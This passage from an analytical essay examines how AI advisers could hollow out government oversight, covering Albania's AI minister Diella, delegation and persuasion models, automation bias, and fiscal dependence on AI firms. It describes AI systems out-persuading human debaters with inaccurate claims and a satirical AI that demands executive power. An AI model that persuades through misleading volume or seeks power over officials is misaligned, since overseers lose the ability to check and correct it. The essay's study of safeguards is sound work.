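In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister responsible for public procurement. A presidential decree had authorised him to create a virtual ministry, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025). Rama said he was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), although the title of minister suggested that the system would decide who won government contracts.

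In practice, Diella has mostly helped citizens use the government's website. In a video in Diella's voice, the government claimed more than 3 million interactions and help with over 160,000 official documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Its role in procurement is much less clear. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that, nearly a year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. She said officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

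Rama has set 2027 as the date for completing the reform. On 17 November 2026 he presented a new centralised purchasing system and announced a second AI system, Gjoni (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). He said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that people would still make the decisions. But according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he also said Diella was being prepared to help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

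A tender's specifications and price ceilings may matter more than the final choice between bids. If a hospital's tender describes a scanner that only one firm makes, the official who approves the winning bid has little left to decide. To keep real authority over such a purchase, officials would need the power to change the specifications before firms bid, and enough knowledge of scanners to see when they should.

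Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports Rama's promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the whole process by hand. Such a check could help a losing bidder find a mistake in the scoring. It would help less if the specification had discouraged other firms from bidding, because the records would then contain no rival bid to compare.

The strongest argument for Diella is that people already manipulate the options. Rama has called Albania a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone, and he argues that a machine has no friends to favour. But people still design and run it. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No evidence has emerged that anyone used Diella to do this, but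 whoever configured a working system could influence thousands of tenders at once, whereas a corrupt official today usually has to rig them one at a time.

### Could AI give legislators more options?

AI might also weaken agenda setters by making alternatives easy to produce. Park lists this among AI's main attractions for organisations that struggle to come up with options. An opposition member with two assistants cannot normally rewrite a 300-page bill, but with a good drafting system she might produce a complete alternative in a few days. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this would lower the barriers to entry, and a setter who asked for 80 would soon face a rival proposal for 50.

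This is probably right about the drafting. The costing is harder, because an estimate often depends on tax records or hospital data that only the government holds. A legislator with an excellent AI system could still be unable to show that her version would cost 50. It is also unclear whether officials could check the estimates they receive.

More drafts also do not guarantee more variety. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku come from competing companies, but without added pressure they favoured the same option in all 20 of Park's decisions, every time he asked. Park built the decisions around values that the companies share, which explains part of this agreement. Legislators would learn more from asking each system to develop a specific alternative than from asking what it recommends.

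A minister with too many options to read will want a shortlist. If an AI system writes it after a thorough search, she may feel less need to look further. She could limit her reliance on the shortlist by reading a few randomly chosen rejected options each time, or by having someone else compile a second list.

Legislatures also have their own reasons to limit alternatives. Romer and Rosenthal note that open competition between proposals can fail to produce a stable winner, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. A controlled agenda always produces a decision. If AI let every member submit hundreds of well-drafted amendments, a government would have a reasonable argument for restricting them, and many members might agree so that the session could finish. The legislature would then have fewer chances to vote on alternatives, even though it could write them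 far more easily than it can today.

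## Could officials check what AI systems tell them?

Officials could check an AI system's advice if they had enough time, access to the underlying data and some way to test the answer. But they will often have good reason not to, and the reason gets stronger as the system improves. An official who approves a cost estimate without testing it may be using her time sensibly. If all her colleagues do the same for years, the department may have nobody left who could spot a bad estimate.

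### When the adviser in effect decides

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who has formal authority, and an agent, who advises her. Suppose they are a minister and her adviser. Several possible projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be disastrous for the minister, so she won't choose blindly. She and the adviser investigate separately. The minister learns the facts with probability E, and the adviser learns them with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

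If the minister learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser says. If only the adviser learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. So he effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the minister's probability of learning the facts and e is the adviser's. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

For a capable minister with an ordinary adviser, E might be 0.6 and e 0.5. The adviser then in effect decides 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, of the time. If she instead has an AI system that nearly always finds a workable plan (e = 0.95), and so many decisions that she can look properly into only one in twenty (E = 0.05), the system in effect decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of the time.

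| Out of 100 decisions | Minister decides on her own knowledge | Adviser in effect decides | Neither knows, so nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| E = 0.05, e = 0.95 | 5 | 90 | 5 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show how much control can shift without any change in the law. The minister can still reject every recommendation, but she now rarely knows of a reason to reject one.

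One way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but Aghion and Tirole warn that a subordinate may not propose what he expects his superior to refuse.

### Why a sensible minister checks less

Suppose the minister's favourite project is worth 100 to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If she has not investigated, she gets 80 on average by approving his proposal and nothing by rejecting it. She would approve it even if the average were only 10.

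If she does not investigate, she can expect 80 × e, where e is the probability that the adviser finds a project. If she learns the facts, she gets 100. Her gain from learning them is therefore 60 when e is 0.5, but only 24 when e is 0.95. In general, the gain is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her favourite project and α, here 0.8, measures how far the adviser's favourite serves her too. She has less reason to investigate when the adviser is better informed or when their interests are closer.

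She may even be better off with less control. She gets 76 on average in the first row of the table and about 77 in the second, where she does much less work. But if she has misjudged the adviser and his favourite project is worth only 40 to her, she gets 68 in the first row and 41 in the second. She could discover her mistake by investigating more of his proposals, but she has stopped doing so because she trusts him.

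Deadlines and shared responsibility can make this worse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with little time makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the agent enough. When several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others, as members of a parliamentary committee might.

AI can also reduce the number of people available to check its work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American military unit that used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets. With it, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. So small a group could not redo all that work to see whether the system was right.

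In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human adviser who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to do the research, so an organisation can benefit from some overload at the top. An AI system presumably searches just as hard however often a minister rejects its proposals. Checking AI systems more closely would therefore take a government time and money, but it probably wouldn't reduce the systems' effort as it could with human advisers.

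A minister who cannot find the best project herself can also refuse to approve a proposal until the adviser proves that it is not harmful. This works only if she can verify the proof. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, with open-ended research, which requires a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Ministers probably need more advice that resembles open-ended research, such as a forecast of a school reform's effects over ten years, than advice that resembles a proof, such as a tax calculation.

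### Can true evidence mislead?

An adviser who never lies can still steer a decision by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. She wants to reach the correct verdict, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

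Of 100 such defendants, 30 would be guilty. A perfect test would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people. The judge knows how the test works, so when it incriminates someone, she correctly concludes that guilt is 50 per cent likely, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

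The evidence doesn't make her right more often. She decides 70 cases correctly, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

A ministry could be in the same position if it asks an AI system whether a job-training scheme works. The system might choose the years, the comparison group and the measure of success, and report every figure accurately. The official who reads the summary could be worse informed than the judge, who at least knows which test the prosecutor chose. But the result depends on the prosecutor wanting convictions. A system with no stake in the scheme might choose its measures badly, but it would not necessarily choose them to get the official's approval.

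A higher standard of proof would protect the judge much better. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions, and only about 3 of those convicted would be innocent. An official could also protect herself by choosing the test before anyone runs it, instead of letting the adviser choose it.

### How well do people check machine advice?

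Psychologists call over-reliance on machines automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older research, which found that people both follow incorrect advice and miss problems that the machine failed to flag. An official reviewing a draft budget could make either mistake, but the second might be harder to avoid, since nothing on the page would prompt her to look.

People do not always over-rely on machines. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks also found automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Results from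 online workers may therefore exaggerate how careless officials would be.

But expertise may protect people less when the machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a better adviser gets less scrutiny. A more accurate system can still reduce the number of wrong decisions, even if officials become much worse at noticing errors. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and officials catch half of its errors, 5 per cent of decisions are wrong. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time and they catch only a tenth of its errors, 0.9 per cent are wrong.

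Kahn and colleagues' own experiment suggests that training helps. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. But cadets who volunteer for a survey may be more careful than their classmates, and differences between the groups other than training could partly or fully explain the result. The task also took only a few minutes and put nobody in danger.

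Too little trust can be just as harmful. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down. An official who overrules a machine to prove her independence does not necessarily make a better decision.

The cadets' adviser was not a language model, the kind of AI system that writes and converses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength depends on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. Language models also explain their advice in fluent prose, which makes the advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

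Asking the system to explain itself is a doubtful safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. People also rely less on the machine if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. A minister could write down what she expects a policy to cost before opening the system's estimate, but for a large programme she might have no idea.

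### What a persuasive adviser adds

An official who has doubts may discuss them with the system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive such conversations can be. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

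The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

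The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). An official who spent five minutes checking each claim would need about three hours to verify a 14-minute conversation containing 37 claims.

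These participants were not officials, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A ministry's system might have no such instruction, although a department could easily give it one before sending it to brief a committee. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a minister who acted on its advice the same day would do so before the effect faded.

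### Would the public notice?

Voters might put pressure on a government whose officials had largely stopped checking what AI systems told them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read descriptions of the state handling taxes, welfare claims and bail. Humans did the work in some descriptions, and AI did it with clear benefits in others. Some of the AI descriptions included a warning that the state might become dependent on the system, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

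Without a warning, AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened people's sense that they were losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. With a warning, trust was lower than under human administration, and the sense of losing control was higher, at about 5.4 compared with 4.14.

The warnings probably account for some of this directly, since people had just read that AI could weaken the state's abilities. The experiment also measured what citizens felt, not what officials could do. Still, it suggests that public trust could be poor evidence that officials are checking AI systems, because people could trust a government more for adopting AI even while its officials checked less, as long as nobody drew attention to the risks.

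### Do rival advisers solve the problem?

The usual remedy is a second adviser with a reason to find fault with the first. Park summarises a 1999 argument by Dewatripont and Tirole that advocates present evidence selectively, but that competition restrains them because the losing side can appeal.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, a defence lawyer who could order a further test that clears every innocent person would cut convictions from 60 to 30. All 30 would be correct, and the judge would not have to learn any forensic science. To do this, the lawyer needs access to the evidence as well as a motive. A rival adviser to a ministry would likewise need something like the Egyptian Controllers' right to demand any information from any official.

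Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study advisers who can disclose verifiable evidence. If disclosing evidence is burdensome, each adviser may disclose less when he expects the others to disclose more, and an extra adviser can leave the decision-maker worse off. If hiding or falsifying evidence is burdensome instead, openness by one adviser encourages openness by the others. A government that hires a second adviser should therefore probably also make concealment harder, for example by requiring both to hand over all their analyses.

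If a human economist argues against an AI system, the official must also be able to judge between them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the system could win simply by making three times as many claims. The official could limit both to the same short length and ask each which one of the other's claims they dispute most. She might then have time to check those two claims properly.

A ministry might try to save money by having two copies of the same AI model argue opposite sides. This could help expose selective evidence, since the opposing copy would look for what the first had left out. It would do much less to catch mistakes that both copies make, just as a defence lawyer gains little from retesting evidence at the same faulty laboratory the prosecution used.

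Suppose each system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. An official investigates only when the two disagree. The table compares systems whose errors are independent with systems that have eight of their ten errors in common:

| Out of 100 questions | The systems disagree | Both are wrong | First system's errors that the official can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
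| Eight errors in common | 4 | 8 | 2 of 10 |

Systems that make the same errors would seem better in daily use, because they would seldom disagree and the official would have less to investigate, but she would miss most of their mistakes.

Only measurement can show how many errors real AI systems share. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models, but they offer no measurements. Buying systems from two companies should help, but to find out how much, a ministry would have to compare the systems' mistakes on questions whose answers it already knows.

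Even a good second system can lose its independence if it sees the first one's answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI systems that judge other work and found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change their verdict even when they could inspect the evidence themselves. Measures that made the judges less responsive to such claims could also remove helpful corrections. It would be simpler to have the second system finish its answer before it sees the first one's.

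None of this would reveal an error that every available system makes. To find such errors, a ministry would need people who can work from the original records without seeing any system's answer. They could check a random sample of decisions. If the systems were all wrong together 8 per cent of the time, a sample of 200 cases should turn up about 16 such errors, enough to show the minister that her trust was misplaced. The team would have to keep doing some of the work by hand to stay good at it. It would also be an obvious target for budget cuts, since it would only confirm the systems' answers in more than nine cases out of ten.

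## Would a state that lives on AI revenue still answer to its legislature?

A legislature could keep its power to vote on all taxes and spending and still be unable to refuse terms set by a few companies that paid for half the budget. Its position would be weakest if those companies could leave easily and the government needed little from anyone else. No rich democracy is near this point. Wages still supply roughly two-fifths of tax revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy states, while AI companies supply very little.

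### Why a government might need its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need things that citizens can withhold. Workers pay taxes and run the economy, soldiers and police carry out orders, and most people obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator has to keep the loyalty of the people in his security forces.

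If AI systems did most of the work, they would generate much of the tax revenue. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace many police and soldiers, including those who might have refused an order. Citizens would still vote, but a government that ignored them or restricted their civil liberties would have less to lose. Governments would adopt AI because it would help them keep up with rival states, save them money, and, if well controlled, not take bribes or build a power base.

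The argument combines four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Governments have served citizens partly because they needed their taxes, work and obedience | Historical studies support it, with many exceptions |
| AI will replace most of what citizens provide | Tax data do not show this yet |
| A government that needs its citizens less will serve them less | Mainly oil states, and researchers disagree about them |
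| Elections alone could not make up for the loss | Very little, since no democracy has been in this position |

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly for the historical claim. He argued that governments became more responsive because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where the state needed educated workers, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. But governments have often taxed people heavily without giving them a say, as Ismail did in Egypt. Being needed probably helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Arabi's soldiers could, and in 1881 they got a pay rise that the Controllers opposed.

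The claim about elections is the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues say only that a state's dependence on its citizens "may be even more significant" than the vote. Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies seldom ignore them, because they vote in large numbers. But those governments still depend on their other citizens, and pensioners might lose their influence if that changed.

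### How much tax revenue comes from wages?

In 2023 the average OECD country raised 23.7 per cent of its tax revenue from personal income tax, 25.5 per cent from social security contributions and 11.9 per cent from corporate income tax, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

Some income tax falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. The OECD (2025) has separated these for 29 countries, where income tax averaged 8.6 per cent of GDP and the part paid on employees' wages averaged 6.0 per cent, or about 70 per cent of the total. If the same proportion applies to the 23.7 per cent of revenue that comes from income tax, wages supply about 42 per cent of revenue once social security contributions are added. This is a rough estimate, because it mixes two groups of countries and the self-employed pay some of the contributions. It also leaves out sales taxes, about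 31 per cent of revenue, which workers largely pay out of their wages.

Taxes on labour provide about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). That figure excludes state and local governments, which rely more on property and sales taxes.

So far, governments have been relying more on taxing wages. Labour taxes pushed total tax revenue in the average OECD country to a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024 (OECD, 2025). In 2025 taxes on a single worker with an average wage took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing that worker, the highest level since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Between 2011 and 2023 the share of income tax that came from wages fell in 19 of 29 countries, but income tax on wages grew as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29.

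AI companies may cost governments more than they pay. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

How far could wages shrink before a government had to find another source of income? Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that taxes on labour may dwindle just when people most need redistribution. They give a formula for the most a government could raise from labour, as a share of GDP: s ÷ (1 + εs). Here s is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how much the taxable income shrinks when taxes rise. Labour's share in the United States has been about 60 per cent for over a century. If ε is 0.5, an invented figure, the limits are as follows:

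| Labour's share of national income | Most the government could raise from labour |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 46 per cent of GDP |
| 41 per cent | 34 per cent of GDP |
| 20 per cent | 18 per cent of GDP |

At a labour share of 41 per cent, taxes on labour could at most match what the average OECD government now raises from all its taxes. The practical limit is much lower, because raising 46 per cent of GDP from labour would require taxing wages at about 77 per cent.

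### When four companies pay half the budget

The table shows an invented country that always raises 100 in tax. The first column uses the rough OECD average, with AI companies' payments set to zero. The other figures are made up.

| | Now | Midway | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Taxes on four AI operators | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| All other taxes | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Paid by the largest operator | 0 | 8 | 20 |
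| Rise in wage taxes needed to replace it | none | 27 per cent | 167 per cent |

The largest operator becomes harder to replace for two reasons: it pays more, and there are fewer wages left to tax instead.

Suppose that, in the case shown in the last column, this operator tells the finance minister it will move abroad unless the legislature drops a bill to put outside inspectors in its data centres. Members would still be free to pass the bill, but if the operator left, they would have to cut a fifth of public spending, borrow the money, or more than double taxes on people who have already lost much of their income. As with any agenda setter, members will accept worse terms when refusing would leave them worse off.

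An operator could also make demands about electricity prices, privacy law or anything else that affects its costs, so legislators might have to consider its reaction to laws unrelated to tax.

Legislators would also lose some of their hold over the government. Ministers who had agreed ten years of payments with four AI operators might seldom need to ask the legislature for new taxes, just as Cromer seldom needed to ask the Egyptian Assembly.

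Legislators would still decide how to divide the money between schools, hospitals and the army. That is a valuable power. In 1882, Britain and France were willing to face a crisis to keep the Egyptian Chamber from deciding how half the budget was spent.

The operator would also lose something by leaving. Say it earns 30 a year after tax in this country and could earn 22 by serving the same customers from abroad. It would then lose money by leaving over any rule that cost it less than 8. If the inspectors would cost it 3, the legislature could insist on them despite a threat to leave. But members would need to know that the figure was 8, and the operator would have good reason to claim it was 1.

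### Pledged taxes and taxpayers who can leave

This dependence differs from that of the Khedive and the sultan, who had pledged particular taxes to creditors. The sultan knew which taxes he had lost, the pledge would end when he paid the debt, and the salt and silk producers who paid the taxes could not easily move abroad.

A government that taxes AI operators receives the money itself, may spend it as it likes, and can legally raise the tax at any time. But the operators may move elsewhere, and they can threaten to do so indefinitely and over any policy.

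The operator may not have to make the threat. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in democracies because jobs and growth depend on investments that governments cannot order companies to make. Officials therefore consider what business wants before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom was writing about economies with thousands of firms. If four firms paid half the budget, each could negotiate directly with the finance minister.

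American states have given up a lot of revenue to attract data centres. Ohio expected a sales tax exemption to cost it $136 million in 2026, but TechRadar's *They seem to have more money than God* reports that the cost was $1.6 billion, just over 5 per cent of the state's tax revenue. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion. Ohio's governor then paused applications for the exemption. The states gave up revenue to compete with each other but kept the right to change their policies, whereas an Ottoman sultan could not have paused the Decree of Muharrem in this way.

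If a government borrowed against future taxes on AI, lenders might ask it to pledge that revenue, as the sultan pledged his share of the surplus for the Baghdad Railway. The government would then owe the money to creditors while still having to keep the AI operators from leaving.

### Do oil states show what would happen?

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from something other than its people's work, usually oil. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Beblawi and Luciani (1987) for the idea that such a government can tax its people very little and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. People who pay no tax then take less part in politics.

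*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The thesis does not depend on this claim, and a better example of it is a government that spends enough to keep its people comfortable and so avoids giving them a vote.

Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil were less democratic than others with similar incomes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries also differ in many other ways. They followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder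 moves to democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had kept. If Andersen and Ross are right, AI revenue would matter politically only once governments collected a large part of it.

This research is mostly about whether dictatorships become democratic, and less about the more relevant question here, whether an established democracy would decay. Norway is the usual counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2023 corporate tax supplied 28.8 per cent of its tax revenue, more than twice the OECD average, but income tax and social security contributions still supplied 45 per cent, compared with an average of 49. Norway also pays its petroleum income into a national fund and generally spends only the expected return, so a bad year for oil does not cause a budget shortfall.

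Norway shows that a democracy can collect a great deal of money from one industry without ceasing to answer to its voters. It does not test the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because the Norwegian government still needs its taxpayers almost as much as other governments do. (The tax figures leave out the state's direct income from oil, so they understate the difference somewhat.)

The comparison with oil states is also too optimistic. A company that dislikes Norwegian taxes has to leave the oil behind, whereas an AI operator may be able to serve the same customers from another country. AI revenue could free rulers from depending on their citizens, as oil revenue can, but leave them dependent on the companies that pay it.

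### Would a token tax help?

In August 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to tax AI by its use. AI models process text in small units called tokens, and companies bill their larger customers by the token. Under the bill, major AI companies would pay either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliates, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5 per cent, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

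Irwin and colleagues propose a similar tax on tokens that people buy for final use, which the government of the customer's country would collect. A company serving Greek users would owe Greece the tax even if its data centres were elsewhere. This would considerably weaken the operator's threat to leave, because moving its machines would no longer reduce the tax and avoiding it would mean giving up its Greek customers.

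The tax could still make a government want more AI use. Greg Casar, the bill's main sponsor, says an advantage of the tax is that revenue would rise if AI use grew quickly. For the same reason, a legislature that restricted AI would lose revenue. It might recover part of the loss if more people kept their jobs, since they would pay more tax on their wages and fewer would need the new public jobs.

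At the proposed starting rates, no government could depend on this tax for half its budget. Half of the average OECD country's tax revenue is about 17 per cent of GDP. Raising that much at 3 per cent would require AI revenue of nearly six times GDP. If people spent 40 per cent of GDP on AI services, raising the same amount would require a rate of about 43 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood add that taxes on human consumption may not raise enough if AI systems eventually use a growing share of resources themselves.

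A finance ministry would also depend on companies for its figures. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to count the tokens and report them. A company that both runs and sells the AI would be counting its own taxable sales. If the count failed, the government would charge an average rate for that type of model, an idea taken from Norwegian taxation. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that neither outside counts nor average rates work yet, so governments would need the inspections now. Businesses that ran models on their own computers could escape the tax unless governments tracked the chips.

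Smaller countries might also face pressure from Washington. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened tariffs on those that refused to withdraw them. Egypt had a comparable problem under the Capitulations, which required it to get foreign governments' consent before taxing their citizens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws.

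Token taxes could therefore make it harder for operators to play one country off against another, but they would not make governments depend on their citizens again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make citizens' position worse. If people lived on public payments funded by AI, the government would have economic power over them, and they would have lost the power that came from funding it through their taxes.

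Public ownership raises the same difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, a national fund would hold the shares and could make annual payments to Americans. The state would have a say as an owner and would keep its shares even if a company moved. But any rule that cut AI profits would also cut the payments to voters, so legislators would have a new reason not to pass it.

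### Could AI revenue make the state stronger?

A government has powers over AI companies that Tewfik never had over his creditors. It can tax their data centres, cut off the electricity, or seize the buildings. An operator cannot move a data centre it has spent billions on, so the government's position should improve once construction is finished. On this view, a country with many data centres gains large tax revenues from companies it can coerce.

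Voters and legislators in the United States are already testing some of these powers. In the elections of November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local measures, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a federal tax on data centres' receipts, and a narrower proposal to withdraw one tax break from AI data centres would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. But these communities and legislators can oppose AI companies partly because the companies pay them so little, so their decisions are weak evidence of how they would act if the companies funded half of their schools.

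Physical control also has limits. The chips in a data centre need replacing every few years, and the operator can install the next ones abroad. Irwin and colleagues note that a few rich countries hold most advanced chips, while many others rent computing power from them and so have little to seize. In the invented country, switching off the largest operator would cost the government 20 of its 100 in revenue and any public services that ran on the operator's systems. The government could threaten to do this, but only at great risk to itself, much as Ismail could dismiss his European ministers only at great risk to himself.

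Even if the government won every dispute with the operators, the legislature might not benefit. Ministers, not members of parliament, would control the police who could enter a data centre and the officials who could cut its power. A government that had seized the AI industry would also have a large income that did not depend on its people's work, and the rentier thesis holds that such an income lets rulers ignore demands for representation. The reply therefore answers the fear that companies will control the state much better than it answers the fear that the state will stop needing its citizens.

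One American proposal would give some of this power to the legislature. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan, not yet a bill, under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that the plan also includes a "government-controlled kill switch". While AI companies paid little tax, Congress could refuse a charter without losing much revenue. Ten years later, refusing to renew the same charter might leave the next budget without a fifth of its money.

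## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

The comparison with Egypt is most useful where a company or a group of officials controls the AI system a government relies on, because they gain the authority the government loses. It is less useful for a system with aims of its own, and least useful for a process that nobody controls. Even in the closest case, a modern government has advantages that Tewfik lacked, including a loyal army, an electorate and, for now, other suppliers.

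### Who would be in Cromer's place?

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells an episode of an animated series in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the United States government exact instructions for eliminating the national debt. The government departs from the instructions, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan. Carvalho thinks the yogurt better represents the people who will control AI, although most viewers would take it to be an AI system.

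A company that owns the system is the closest match to Cromer. It has its own interests, holds no public office and knows more about its product than the customer does. A dispute in the United States in 2026 tested how much influence this gives such a company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". In February the defence secretary gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). In March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

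A federal appeals court upheld the removal on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as a 2018 law defines the word, by training restrictions into it. The judges did not doubt that the company meant well, but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A month earlier, a court in California had set aside a parallel order under a narrower law.

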